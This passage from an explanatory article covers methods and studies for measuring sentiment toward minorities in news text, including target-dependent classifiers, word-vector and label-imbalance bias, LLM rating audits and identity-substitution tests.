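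The method removes "hate", "crime", "killed", "arrested", "murder", "marriage" and "family" from the four invented passages. The tribute to the teacher then scores 3 / 13 = 0.23 and the two neutral-sounding reports score zero, which are sensible results. But the argument against gay couples still scores 0.09, because the program cannot detect that "protect" refers to protection from them.

Topic words can also carry the attitude. In "Their marriage is a crime", deleting "crime" removes the insult and leaves a neutral sentence.

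### Scoring the sentiment toward a named target

Target-dependent classification addresses the problem more directly. The classifier receives a sentence and a target, such as a person named in it, and labels only the sentiment toward that target. "The imam condemned the attacker" can then get two labels, perhaps neutral for the imam and negative for the attacker. A classifier trained on such pairs has to learn which words apply to which person.

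*A Spanish dataset for Targeted Sentiment Analysis of political headlines* (2022) tested classifiers on headlines about candidates in Argentina's 2019 election. Classifiers that received both the headline and the candidate's name did better than those that received only the headline.

Sentiment is still harder to classify in news than in tweets and reviews. The best classifier in *Towards Target-dependent Sentiment Classification in News Articles* correctly identified an average of 69.8 percent of the examples in each sentiment class, while the same method reached between 75.6 and 82.2 percent on tweets and reviews. In 40 percent of the errors the researchers examined, the sentence did express the predicted sentiment, but toward someone else.

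To improve on this, Hamborg and Donnay (2021) built a larger collection, *NewsMTSC*. They took sentences from American political news, marked one person in each, and had five crowdworkers rate the sentiment toward that person on a seven-point scale. They asked the workers to take the perspective of the sentence's author, which made it easier to set aside their own opinion of, say, a well-known politician. The researchers then reduced the ratings to positive, neutral or negative and kept only sentences on which at least four of the five workers agreed, leaving about 11,300 examples.

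Their classifier works in stages:

1. A language model reads the sentence and the target together and turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. "Killed" gets different numbers in "the man killed a guard" and "the man killed by a guard".
2. The program adds each word's labels from several sentiment lexicons, and a 1 or 0 for whether the word is part of the target.
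3. A second network reads the combined numbers forwards and backwards along the sentence, and a final step picks one of the three labels.

During training, the program adjusts both networks to bring their outputs closer to the human label for that target, without anyone having to write grammar rules.

Hamborg and Donnay report results as F1, a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and equals 100 for a perfect classifier. Their classifier scored 83.1 on sentences chosen to resemble ordinary political news, compared with 81.7 for the best earlier method. It scored 82.5 on sentences that mention at least two people, compared with 81.2. Confusion between targets accounted for 14 percent of the errors they examined in the first set and 20 percent in the second.

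Later work has mostly tested whether general language models can do the task without special training. *LLMs for Targeted Sentiment in News Headlines* (Juroš, Majer and Šnajder, 2024) compares several models with classifiers trained for each language. The table shows F1 for GPT-4 with only a short prompt and for the trained classifiers.

| Headlines | GPT-4 | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| English, labeled by crowdworkers | 68.8 | 63.6 |
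| English, labeled by researchers | 63.2 | 56.2 |
| Polish | 69.5 | 61.9 |
| Spanish | 67.0 | 66.7 |
| Croatian | 65.9 | 74.9 |

Juroš and colleagues think the Croatian result differs because the annotators followed detailed written guidelines. The classifier could learn these from examples, but the short prompt left them out. When they added the guidelines to the prompt, GPT-4's score rose to 70.2, still below the trained classifier's. On Russian news sentences, *Large Language Models in Targeted Sentiment Analysis* (2024) also got its best result by training a model for the task, while models given only a prompt did about as well as older trained classifiers.

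Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The scores are also hard to compare with the 83.1 on *NewsMTSC*, because that collection leaves out sentences people disagreed on. The Croatian annotators agreed only moderately and the English ones even less, and a model cannot reliably match a label that another person would have chosen differently.

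### What target scores miss

*NewsMTSC* includes only individual people as targets because Hamborg and Donnay removed all others, so their results do not show how well the method handles "Muslims" or "immigrants". In the fourth invented passage, a classifier might reasonably give the arrested man a negative label, but it would be wrong to count that as a negative attitude toward Muslims. A study that adds up the scores of individual Muslims would make this mistake and would again measure how often they appear in crime news.

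The agreement rule also removed almost half of the sentences the workers rated. Many of these were ambiguous or contained both praise and criticism, as a lot of writing about minorities does. A classifier that scores 83 on the remaining sentences would probably do worse on a complete newspaper.

Even people find implied judgment difficult. Balahur and colleagues found that their system erred mostly on quotations with no charged words, such as "He was the one behind all these atomic policies". Language models handle indirect criticism better than lexicons do, but they can only use the text they are given. *Towards Target-dependent Sentiment Classification in News Articles* describes a sentence that contrasts Trump's attitude toward immigration with Obama's. Annotators called it neutral toward Trump, though the rest of the article might have made it slightly negative. Missing context also explained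 about a tenth of the errors that Hamborg and Donnay examined in their collection. Giving the model the whole article would help.

A program that scores one sentence at a time will not detect hostility in the choice of stories. Hamborg and Donnay explicitly leave out which events a newspaper covers, whom it quotes, and how much space and prominence it gives an article. De Smedt and colleagues describe social media users who post hardly any hateful language but share one crime report after another, choosing those that fit their worldview. Each report may be accurate and neutral toward the people in it, even though the selection is hostile.

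Scoring sentiment toward a specific target does not remove bias toward identity terms either. Hamborg and Donnay's best classifier used three lexicons, including the NRC lexicon, which has labels for "black" and "white". The lexicons improved accuracy by 2.6 points on sentences with several people, but Hamborg and Donnay did not check how those labels affected the classifier's scores. Juroš and colleagues left the targets' names visible to their models and warn that the models' biases could therefore affect the results.

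### Whether tone matters in itself

Some researchers may not want to remove the effect of topic. If a newspaper mentions Muslims mostly in reports about bombings, its readers would see the word "Muslim" next to "bomb" and "killed" hundreds of times a year and might come to associate them, even if every report is fair. Psychologists call the basic effect evaluative conditioning. People like a thing less after repeatedly seeing it paired with something unpleasant. On this view, the average tone of articles that mention a group is worth measuring whatever the journalists' attitude. Average tone also reflects which stories a newspaper chooses to run, which target scores miss.

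The argument has some force, especially for headlines, which many people read without reading the article. But if only the nearby words affected a group's reputation, sympathetic reports of hate crimes would damage it, and essays about protecting the family from gay couples would improve the reputation of gay people. Readers understand sentences, and a report of an attack can make them feel sorry for the victims and angry at the attacker.

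A more plausible version concerns what readers learn rather than how pleasant the words are. Someone who hears of Muslims only in connection with terrorism may overestimate how many Muslims are terrorists. Average tone is a rough indicator of that kind of coverage, but a count of articles by subject would measure it better because it would separate reports of attacks by Muslims from those of attacks on them.

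Even a researcher who fully accepts the argument has to correct for identity terms. The argument is about the words around a group's name, so the tool's score for the name itself should not count toward the result.

Balahur and colleagues, Mejova and colleagues, and Hamborg and Donnay all analysed texts and did not measure their effects on readers. A direct test would have some people read sympathetic reports of hate crimes and others read hostile arguments about protecting the family, then compare how they feel about the minority group. If tone matters regardless of attitude, those who read the sympathetic reports should end up thinking worse of the group.

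## How trained classifiers and language models learn to score identity terms

Trained classifiers and language models learn to score words like "Muslim" and "gay" from associations in text, and their developers don't choose the scores. The associations can come from the word vectors that a classifier uses, from an imbalance in its labeled examples, or from the general text on which developers first train a language model. A researcher can delete a wrong label on "mosque" from a lexicon, but these systems have no such entries to delete.

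### Word vectors

A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word. A program computes vectors from a large collection of text, adjusting the numbers until words with similar neighbours have similar vectors. "Excellent" and "superb" have similar vectors because writers use them in similar contexts. The program uses only a word's neighbours, so the vector for a group's name reflects the words people tend to write near that name.

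Vectors let a classifier score words that were not among its training examples. Suppose each vector has only two numbers, with "delightful" at (2, 1) and "dreadful" at (−2, 1). A classifier trained on many such pairs might learn to multiply the first number by 3 and ignore the second. Suppose also that a first name is at (−0.5, 4), and that its first number is slightly negative because the name often appears in crime reports. The classifier would score the name 3 × −0.5 = −1.5, even though nobody labeled it. A lexicon without an entry for the name would have given it zero.

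Robyn Speer, who worked on the language database ConceptNet, demonstrated the effect in July 2017. The tutorial, ConceptNet's *How to make a racist AI without really trying*, builds a sentiment classifier by taking the most common option at every step:

1. Speer downloaded ready-made vectors for about 1.9 million words, each with 300 numbers. Their makers had computed them from web pages with a method called GloVe.
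2. Speer looked up the vectors of the words in Hu and Liu's opinion lexicon, marked each word as positive or negative, and set a tenth of them aside for testing.
3. A simple classifier learned to tell positive from negative words by their vectors alone. It got 95 percent of the test words right.
4. To score a sentence, the program averaged the scores of its words. A word's score is the logarithm of the odds that it is positive, so zero means even odds.

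The results look sensible for sentences that openly express an opinion. "This example is pretty cool" scores 3.89 and "meh, this example sucks" scores −1.18. Speer then tried sentences that express no opinion.

| Sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| Let's go get Italian food | 2.04 |
| Let's go get Chinese food | 1.41 |
| Let's go get Mexican food | 0.39 |
| My name is Emily | 2.23 |
| My name is Heather | 1.40 |
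| My name is Yvette | 0.98 |
| My name is Shaniqua | −0.47 |

The last four sentences have four words each and differ only in the name, so the gap of 2.70 between the Emily and Shaniqua sentences means that the scores of the two names differ by about 10.8. That is roughly the distance between "world-famous" (6.9) and "fragile" (−4.0) in the same classifier.

To check that this was more than a few unlucky examples, Speer scored 153 first names typical of white, Black, Hispanic and Muslim people. A name's group accounted for 21 percent of the variation in scores, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than one time in a million. Scores still varied a great deal within each group, enough that "Mohammed" (0.83) scored higher than "Hank" (0.39).

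Adding 800 neutral words to the training data as a third class hardly changed Speer's results. The original classifier had seen only positive and negative words, so it could not learn that a word can be neutral, but this seems to explain little of the bias.

Training the vectors on news text did not reduce the bias either. Speer measured the bias as the ratio of the variation between groups to the variation within them, which was 13.0 for the web vectors and 15.6 for vectors trained on Google News. With ConceptNet vectors, which had been adjusted to weaken such associations, the ratio fell to 3.8 and accuracy on the test words rose to 97 percent. Speer took this as proof that reducing bias does not reduce accuracy. The result shows that the associations with names were not needed for good accuracy, but the adjusted vectors also included information from ConceptNet's own database, which may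 explain some of the gain.

Speer looked at names from four groups. *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models* (Rozado, 2020) covered many more kinds of people, using seven sets of vectors trained on news, Wikipedia, Twitter and web pages. For each comparison, Rozado added up the vectors for one side (such as "man" and "men") and for the other (such as "woman" and "women"), then subtracted one total from the other. The result is a direction from one group to the other, and every word has a position along it. Rozado placed the 3,623 positive and negative words of the General Inquirer along each direction and checked whether the positive words lay closer to one group.

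| Comparison | Side closer to negative words | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| First names of Black and white Americans | Black Americans' names | Most sets of vectors |
| Muslims and Christians | Muslims | Consistent, mild to moderate |
| Conservatives and liberals | Conservatives | All sets of vectors |
| Old and young people | Old people | Consistent |
| Working or middle class and wealthy | Working or middle class | Consistent |
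| Men and women | Men | Most sets, but close to neutral for first names |
| Non-religious and religious people | Non-religious people | Several sets, very mild |
| Words for ethnic groups | Mixed | Direction varies |
| Sexual orientation | Neither | Direction varies |

Repeating the analysis with 16 other lexicons gave similar results. The main difference was that most of them, unlike the General Inquirer, showed a very slight negative association for common nouns that refer to African Americans.

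Rozado found 28 earlier papers on bias in word vectors. Of these, 26 discussed gender, 15 discussed race or ethnicity, and none examined political views or sexual orientation. Rozado suggests that the politics of university staff may partly explain why researchers neglected bias against conservatives, but admits that this would not explain why they neglected bias against Muslims.

The seven sets of vectors agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.77, although they came from very different texts. The associations therefore seem to be common across written English, and a researcher can't avoid them by choosing a more respectable source. The size of the effect on a news study is harder to judge, because Rozado measured vectors and did not train a classifier on them. The comparisons are also relative, so they show that "Muslims" is closer to negative words than "Christians" is, but not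 whether either word would score below zero.

A negative association can also mean different things. Rozado points out that lexicons label both "sufferer" and "uncompassionate" as negative, although "sufferer" invites sympathy and "uncompassionate" is a reproach. For conservatives, the closest words were mostly reproaches, such as "intolerant" and "narrowminded". A group that often appears in the news as the victim of attacks could acquire an equally negative vector from words that invite sympathy. A classifier like Speer's would give a lower score to text that names either group, so its scores would again conflate tone with attitude.

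### Unbalanced labels

A classifier can learn to score an identity term, even from neutral word vectors, if the term appears more often under one label than another. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, found this in a classifier for toxic comments. Raters had labeled 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, counting a comment as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave the discussion. Early classifiers trained on these comments gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man".

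In the training data, "gay" appeared in 3 percent of toxic comments but only 0.5 percent of comments overall. About 9.6 percent of the comments in the test set were toxic. If the same holds for the training comments, then

share of comments with "gay" that are toxic = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 = 0.58

A logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, shows what happens next. Suppose its only information is whether a comment contains "gay":

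log-odds of toxic = b + w × (1 if the comment contains "gay", otherwise 0)

Training starts with w at zero. Each comment that contains the word then raises w if the comment is more toxic than the classifier predicted, and lowers it if the comment is less toxic. Out of 1,000 such comments, 576 are toxic, but the classifier at first predicts about 94, based on the rate among comments without the word, so w rises overall. It stops rising when the average prediction for these comments reaches 58 percent, at w = 2.58 and b = −2.27. The classifier then gives "I am a gay man" a 58 percent chance of being toxic and "I am a tall man" a 9 percent chance.

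A real classifier uses all the words in a comment. If most toxic comments containing "gay" also contain a swear word, the classifier will assign some of the weight to the swear word. The weight left on "gay" reflects the toxicity that the other words don't explain, and it will be large where people use "gay" itself as the insult.

Dixon and colleagues used a neural network, which can in principle learn that "gay" is harmless after "I am a". They argue that the network had too few harmless examples to learn this. By the arithmetic above, "gay" appeared in about 640 comments, of which only about 270 were harmless.

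The last column of this table shows the results of the same calculation for other terms in their data. These shares are approximate because the published frequencies are rounded.

| Term | Share of toxic comments with the term | Share of all comments with the term | Implied chance that a comment with the term is toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
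| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 24% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 12% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

Words for gay people have rates far above the overall rate of 9.6 percent. The rates for "black" and "white" are close to it, so an imbalance in the labels would barely affect those two words.

Dixon and colleagues tested their explanation by adding 4,620 harmless passages that contained the affected terms to the training text. The differences in false alarms between terms shrank by more than a quarter. Adding the same number of randomly chosen passages instead did not reduce the differences. This is good evidence that the imbalance caused the problem, rather than a shortage of training text.

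Toxicity differs from negative sentiment. "Muslims are grieving" is negative but not abusive. Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards Procedural Fairness* that "You are so smart for a woman" is an insult that contains a positive word. The percentages for "gay" therefore don't show how a particular sentiment classifier scores the word. But the same mechanism applies to sentiment labels. If most training sentences that mention refugees describe drownings and closed borders, a sentiment classifier will learn a negative weight for "refugee", even if people labeled every sentence correctly.

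Researchers cannot tell from the scores alone where a bias came from. ConceptNet's *You weren't supposed to actually implement it, Google* (August 2017) reported that Perspective, a Google offshoot's tool for spotting toxic comments, rated "Islam is a major world religion" 66 percent likely to seem toxic, compared with 37 percent for Christianity. The post attributed the gap to word vectors, but unbalanced labels could also produce it.

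### Fine-tuned language models

Most classifiers since about 2019 start from a language model trained to predict missing or upcoming words in a very large amount of unlabeled text. Researchers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of labeled examples. The model computes new numbers to represent a word in each sentence, so it can tell the senses of "black" apart, but it can still carry associations from both rounds of training.

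The first round of training uses far more text than fine-tuning does. In *Blacks is to Anger as Whites is to Joy?*, Kadan, Deepak and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned four models to detect emotions, using about 10,000 sentences. One of the models, BERT, had first been trained on Wikipedia and a collection of books. The copies of these that Kadan and colleagues examined contain about 187 million sentences. Almost everything such a classifier has learned about Muslims or Black people must therefore come from text that nobody labeled for emotion.

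They then gave the classifiers pairs of sentences that differed only in the group named. The predicted emotion for "White people are very ambitious as a whole" was joy, but for the same sentence about Black people it was anger. For a sentence about falling in love with a Christian man's looks it was joy, but for the Muslim version it was fear. In other pairs, only the strength of the predicted emotion differed. "My man friend made me feel alarmed" got a fear score of 0.69, and the version with "queer friend" got 0.94. Kadan and colleagues picked these striking examples as illustrations, so the typical difference is probably smaller. Across their full test sets, they found statistically significant differences by gender, race and religion.

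Nejadgholi and colleagues examined how a fine-tuned toxicity classifier combines an identity term with the sentiment around it. Its developers had trained it on 1.8 million comments, with an additional objective meant to reduce bias, and it made fewer errors than usual on harmless sentences about minorities.

The researchers took short sentences such as "They are terrible", averaged the network's internal numbers for them, and shifted its numbers for 1,000 unrelated tweets very slightly in the direction of that average. When the sentences used strongly negative adjectives, the toxicity score rose for 87 percent of the tweets on average. When the adjectives were neutral or positive, it never rose. On these adjectives, the classifier used sentiment as one would hope.

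When "Muslims", "Gay people" or "Black people" replaced "They" as the subject, the toxicity score tended to rise even if the adjective was very positive. For example, "Black people are wonderful" raised a text's toxicity score. With "Disabled people", the classifier made the opposite error and stopped reacting to negative adjectives.

The test covers one classifier and one sentence pattern, and it records the direction of tiny changes, so it doesn't show how far a whole article's score would move. It shows that a group's name can override sentiment that a model has processed correctly. Average accuracy would not have revealed this, nor would the usual checks for equal error rates, which the developers had already used to improve the classifier.

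### Asking a language model for a rating

A researcher who prompts a general language model to rate an article doesn't need labeled examples, and so avoids any imbalance in them. The model still has the associations it learned in its first round of training, and the later training that turns it into a helpful assistant may add others. Researchers test whether these associations affect the ratings by changing only who a text is about and comparing the results.

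The largest study of this kind concerns politicians. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) took sentences from European news and removed those that would become false or ungrammatical with another name. This left 450 sentences, a third positive toward the person mentioned, a third neutral and a third negative. They prepared male and female versions of these, inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into each sentence, and asked seven models for the sentiment toward the politician, in six languages. This gave nearly 25 million ratings.

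To measure how much the labels varied with the name, they computed the entropy of the labels for each sentence:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃)

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares of names that received a positive, neutral and negative label. If every name gets "neutral", H is zero. With base-2 logarithms, H is 0.47 if 90 percent of names get "neutral" and 10 percent get "negative", and 1 if the names are split evenly between two labels. The model's inconsistency is the average of H over the 450 sentences.

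Every model was inconsistent in every language. The labels were more positive for left-wing and centrist politicians than for those on the right and far right, and this gap was largest in English, French and Spanish. The prompt explicitly asked for sentiment toward the named person, so telling a model which target to assess does not stop the target's name from affecting the answer.

Larger models classified the sentences more accurately but also showed stronger political bias. The version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) favoured the left over the far right more than the version with 8 billion, and two sizes of the Chinese model Qwen differed in the same way. Elbouanani and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more of the patterns in their training text. Consistent with this, the models gave very similar labels to politicians with similar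 careers, such as Joe Biden and Kamala Harris, which suggests that they used stored knowledge about each person as well as the sentence.

Names like Biden's are associated with a political record, unlike identity terms such as "Muslim", so a control experiment in the same study is closer to the case of minorities. Elbouanani and colleagues replaced each politician with an invented person of the same gender, birth year and country. Most of the political bias disappeared, but the models still rated female names slightly higher than male ones (averages of 0.03 and −0.01) and tended to rate Russian and non-Western names lower. The researchers call these effects minor and acknowledge that they did not check whether any of the invented names had political associations.

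For religious and sexual minorities, the closest test of recent models asks for hate speech labels instead of sentiment. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, used 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a published set of test cases, and filled each with seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. In September 2026 they gave the sentences to four models that are cheap enough for labeling large collections. For each group they calculated how much more often a model was wrong about that group than about the others in the same template:

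excess error = average over templates of (error for this group − average error for the other six)

A template that the model gets wrong only for women adds 1 to the sum, while one it gets wrong for all seven groups adds nothing, because that sentence is hard regardless of which group it mentions.

All four models were more than 95 percent accurate overall. On the 325 hateful templates, though, Hy4 Preview missed hostility toward women 8.3 percentage points more often than hostility toward the other groups, and hostility toward immigrants 2.9 points more often. DeepSeek Flash missed hostility toward women 4.4 points more often. None of the four models had a statistically significant excess of missed hostility toward Muslims, gay people, trans people, Black people or disabled people.

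The models also had to explain each label. When Hy4 Preview missed a hateful sentence about women, it usually described the sentence as personal dislike or as aimed at an individual. For the same wording about another group, it referred to that group's protected status. Wang and Song acknowledge that such explanations don't reliably show how a model reached its answer, but the difference in explanations is consistent with the errors. Adding a definition of hate speech that named sex as a protected characteristic did not eliminate the gap.

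Wang and Song found little difference between groups on the harmless templates. Across the whole test set, the models seemed to flag harmless sentences about some groups more often, but this difference came mostly from slurs that members of a group have reclaimed, which HateCheck includes only for some groups.

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used real comments in place of templates. Nine models, among them Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, answered ten questions about each social media comment, one of them about its sentiment. Thousands of people had already answered the same questions. The researchers fitted a Rasch model, a statistical method from educational testing that separates the difficulty of a question from the strictness of the person marking it:

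log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

The left side is the odds that a rater picks one answer over the next milder one. On the right side, θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how much hatefulness the question requires, α is the rater's severity, and τ_k is the additional step needed for that answer. A rater with high severity needs more evidence before calling a comment hateful.

If a model rates every comment with the same severity, it will misjudge overall hostility but still compare groups fairly. The comparison becomes unfair when severity depends on whom the comment is about. Sachdeva and Boudol found that the models differed systematically from people in how they responded to the target's identity, even though the scale built from the models' ratings ranked comments in nearly the same order as the human scale (correlation 0.92). A high correlation with human ratings is therefore weak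 evidence that a model treats groups alike.

This design has the advantage of using natural language, but the comments about Muslims differ from the comments about women in more than the group they mention. The design also compares models with human ratings, so when a model and the raters disagree about a group, the raters may be the ones who are biased.

None of these studies changes "Muslim" to "Christian" or "gay" to "straight" in a news sentence and has a current model score the sentiment. *BTC-SAM* (2025) comes close to providing the material for such a test. It uses language models to write paired test sentences for sentiment tools, including pairs on religion and sexual orientation. Some pairs are well matched, such as one about an "edgy" artist who is bisexual in one version and straight in the other. Others change too much at once. In one pair, a pastor eats soup at a church and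 an imam eats biryani at a mosque, both at a Ramadan celebration. If the scores differ, the cause could be the religion, the food or the oddity of celebrating Ramadan in a church.

### Text that language models write themselves

Many more studies examine what language models write about minorities. Ostrow and Lopez (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, found stereotypes in models' survey answers and creative writing. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) had models complete texts about different ethnic groups and compared the sentiment of the completions with Wikipedia's.

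These results matter to people who read text written by models, but they don't show how a model rates a newspaper article. A model could write flattering portraits of a group and still give lower ratings to other people's articles about that group, or the reverse, because writing depends on what the model would say next and rating depends on how it interprets existing text.

Sentiment tools used to measure generated text may also react to identity terms. In *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*, 12.6 percent of the Wikipedia text about Hispanic and Latino Americans was classified as negative, the highest share of any ethnic group. Wikipedia may describe this group more negatively, or the sentiment tool may have reacted to the group's name, so using such figures as evidence about bias in sentiment tools would be circular.

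### Whether newer models shift scores less

Newer models seem to be better on short, plainly harmless statements. Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues reported in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2019) that toxicity classifiers of the time flagged "Some people are gay" but not "Some people are straight". By 2026, Wang and Song's four models treated harmless sentences about all seven groups almost alike. But HateCheck dates from 2021, and the models may have seen its sentences during training, which would make them look less biased than they are on unfamiliar text.

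In the results for politicians, by contrast, the larger models had the stronger bias. All seven of those models are old now, and a finding about larger models may not apply to newer ones. But newer models generally encode more information about the world, including about groups and what people say about them, so there is no reason to expect the problem to disappear as models improve.

The two findings may both hold because a capable model can score a sentence with an obvious sentiment correctly, whoever it is about. News sentences are often ambiguous, and the model may then rely on expectations associated with a name. If so, tests on short sentences will underestimate the bias in scores for newspaper articles. These studies did not directly compare clear and ambiguous sentences, so this explanation is a guess.

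A small bias can distort average scores even when it changes few yes/no labels. A label changes only if the bias moves a sentence across the cutoff between yes and no. Suppose a model rates articles from 1 to 5 and gives those about one group 0.1 points less than they deserve. Few yes/no labels would change, but the group's average would be 0.1 too low, and in a study of a million articles that difference would be highly statistically significant.

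A shift in favour of minorities is also plausible, because developers train chatbots to avoid demeaning people, but there is little evidence of it in sentiment ratings. Elbouanani and colleagues found slightly higher ratings for women's names but lower ones for non-Western names.

Whether a bias in hate speech labels favours a group depends on how the labels are used. Hy4 Preview detected hostility toward Muslims more readily than hostility toward women. This protects Muslims when the model moderates a website, but if a researcher uses the same labels to compare newspaper coverage, Muslims will seem to face more hostility than women even where the wording is identical.

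Results for one model are also a poor guide to results for another. Wang and Song gave four models the same instructions on the same two days. Changing only the group altered the label on 10.5 percent of the hateful templates for Hy4 Preview, 6.2 percent for DeepSeek Flash, 2.2 percent for GLM-5.3-Flash and 0.9 percent for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. The four models' overall accuracy differed by little more than one percentage point, and the most consistent model was the least accurate.

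## Tests that change only the identity term

A researcher who uses a commercial sentiment service usually can't inspect how it treats the word "gay". A substitution test requires only the scores, so it works on any tool. The researcher measures the score shift for hundreds or thousands of sentence pairs and checks whether the shifts follow a pattern.

### How to build a test

Several later audits borrow from the Equity Evaluation Corpus, the test sentences that Kiritchenko and Mohammad wrote for their 2018 study of competition systems. They built it in three steps:

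1. They wrote eleven templates, which are short sentences with gaps. Seven have a gap for a person and another for an emotion word, as in "The conversation with [person] was [emotion word]". The other four have only the gap for a person, as in "I saw [person] in the market".
2. They listed 60 ways to fill the person gap. Forty are first names, ten each for African American women, African American men, European American women and European American men. The rest are ten matched pairs such as "my daughter" and "my son".
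3. For each template with an emotion gap they chose 20 words, five each for anger, fear, joy and sadness.

Filling the gaps in every possible way gives 7 × 60 × 20 + 4 × 60 = 8,640 sentences. A tester can use the templates with emotion words to see whether an identity term affects the score as much in a happy sentence as in an angry one, and the templates without them to see the term's effect by itself.

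To test for gender bias, Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared the scores of sentence pairs such as "The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking" and "The conversation with my dad was heartbreaking". For race, they compared each sentence's average score across the 20 African American names with its average across the 20 European American names. This gave 1,584 comparisons per system for gender and 144 for race.

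A paired t-test then shows whether the shifts are consistent:

t = d / (s / √n)

Here d is the average shift, n is the number of pairs, and s is the standard deviation of the shifts across pairs. Most tools give a sentence the same score every time, so s mostly reflects how much the shift depends on the rest of the sentence, rather than random error.

Suppose two tools both have an average shift of −0.01 over 144 pairs. If s is 0.02 for the first tool, then t = −0.01 / (0.02 / 12) = −6, a result so extreme that it would almost never arise by chance. If s is 0.06 for the second, t is only −2, which just passes the usual 5 percent threshold. The evidence of a consistent bias is much stronger for the first tool, whose shifts vary less.

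Kiritchenko and Mohammad ran 438 tests, two for each of 219 sets of scores. With a 5 percent threshold, that many tests of unbiased tools would produce about 22 false alarms, so they used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Under the corrected threshold, the tool with t = −6 still counts as biased, but the tool with t = −2 does not.

### Average shift and spread

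A tool can have an average shift near zero even if its scores change a lot for particular names. In *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) describe a tool that scored "I hate Katy Perry" at −0.10 and "I hate Rihanna" at −0.60, on a scale from −1 to 1. They proposed measuring average shift and spread separately. The average shift for a name is the mean change in score when that name replaces a pronoun. The spread is how much a sentence's score varies when different names are put into it.

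One test replaced "he" or "she" in 4,000 real online comments with the names of controversial public figures. For a typical comment, the standard deviation of the scores across names was 0.07 to 0.08, and the gap between the highest and lowest scores (the range) was 0.36 to 0.42. The range tends to grow with the number of names, so it is a poor way to compare tests that use lists of different lengths.

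Very different behaviour can produce the same average of single-pair shifts. On a scale from 1 to 5, an average shift of 0.12 could mean that 3 sentences in 100 flip from one end of the scale to the other, or that 12 in 100 move by one point.

In a comparison of two groups over thousands of articles, a consistent shift matters more than scattered errors, which largely cancel out. In a study of only a few people or a few dozen articles, scattered errors can change the result.

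### Names and gendered words in competition systems

The 219 sets of scores came from 50 teams in a 2018 competition to analyse the emotions in tweets. Most of the sets measured the intensity of anger, fear, joy or sadness. Only 36 measured valence, and the table shows how many of those were consistently higher for one group.

| Comparison | Higher for the first group | Higher for the second group | No significant difference |
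|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 22 | 9 | 5 |
| African American and European American names | 4 | 29 | 3 |

Most systems rated sentences about women as more positive than the same sentences about men. Ungless and colleagues later cited the study as evidence of bias against women and Black people, but the valence scores support only the claim about Black people. In the emotion ratings, more systems scored sentences about women higher for joy and anger, while more scored sentences about men higher for fear. African American names usually raised the scores for anger, fear and sadness.

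In the systems with a significant bias, the average differences in score were at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, although changing one word could shift a single sentence's score by as much as 0.34.

The systems with no significant difference were not necessarily fairer. On the four emotion tasks, their scores for matched male and female sentences typically differed by about 0.04, roughly twice as much as in the systems that favoured one gender, but the differences went in both directions and cancelled out. Most of the systems with no significant difference were also poor at rating real tweets.

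Kiritchenko and Mohammad concluded that bias was more widespread for race than for gender. Their design may have contributed to this result. Each race comparison averages over 20 names on each side, while most gender comparisons use only one phrase on each side. Averaging smooths out differences between individual names, which makes a small shift easier to detect.

The researchers did not have enough information about the systems to trace the causes, but the results of one of their own systems suggest an explanation. It learned only from the words in the competition's labeled tweets, without word vectors or lexicons, and its scores for the two sets of names differed by less than 0.002. Few of the names probably occurred in those tweets. Systems with larger differences must have learned about the names elsewhere, and ready-made word vectors are a likely source.

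### Queer identities in commercial services

Ungless and colleagues reused ten of these templates for their audit, published in February 2023. They combined 30 terms for gender, sexuality and trans status into phrases such as "transgender bisexual woman", which produced 29,472 sentences. They scored the sentences with commercial services from Google, Amazon and IBM and with LIWC, VADER and AFINN. They averaged each group's scores for each of 124 combinations of template and emotion word, then ran a paired t-test on the averages.

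They expected queer people to get lower scores than other people. Only LIWC scored them lower, and it did so because its formula penalizes longer phrases. VADER and AFINN showed no overall pattern, and the three commercial services tended to rate queer people more favorably. The table gives the commercial services' average scores. Google and IBM score from −1 to 1. Amazon's figures are its confidence, from 0 to 1, that a sentence is negative, so a higher number is worse.

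| Service | Comparison | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Queer and non-queer people | −0.218 | −0.246 |
| Google | Queer women and queer men | −0.250 | −0.201 |
| IBM | Queer and non-queer people | −0.409 | −0.444 |
| IBM | Binary transgender and explicitly cisgender queer people | −0.510 | −0.445 |
| Amazon | Queer and non-queer people | 0.552 | 0.614 |
| Amazon | Queer women and queer men | 0.590 | 0.580 |

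The Google and IBM averages are all below zero because three quarters of the emotion words express anger, fear or sadness, so only the differences between groups matter here.

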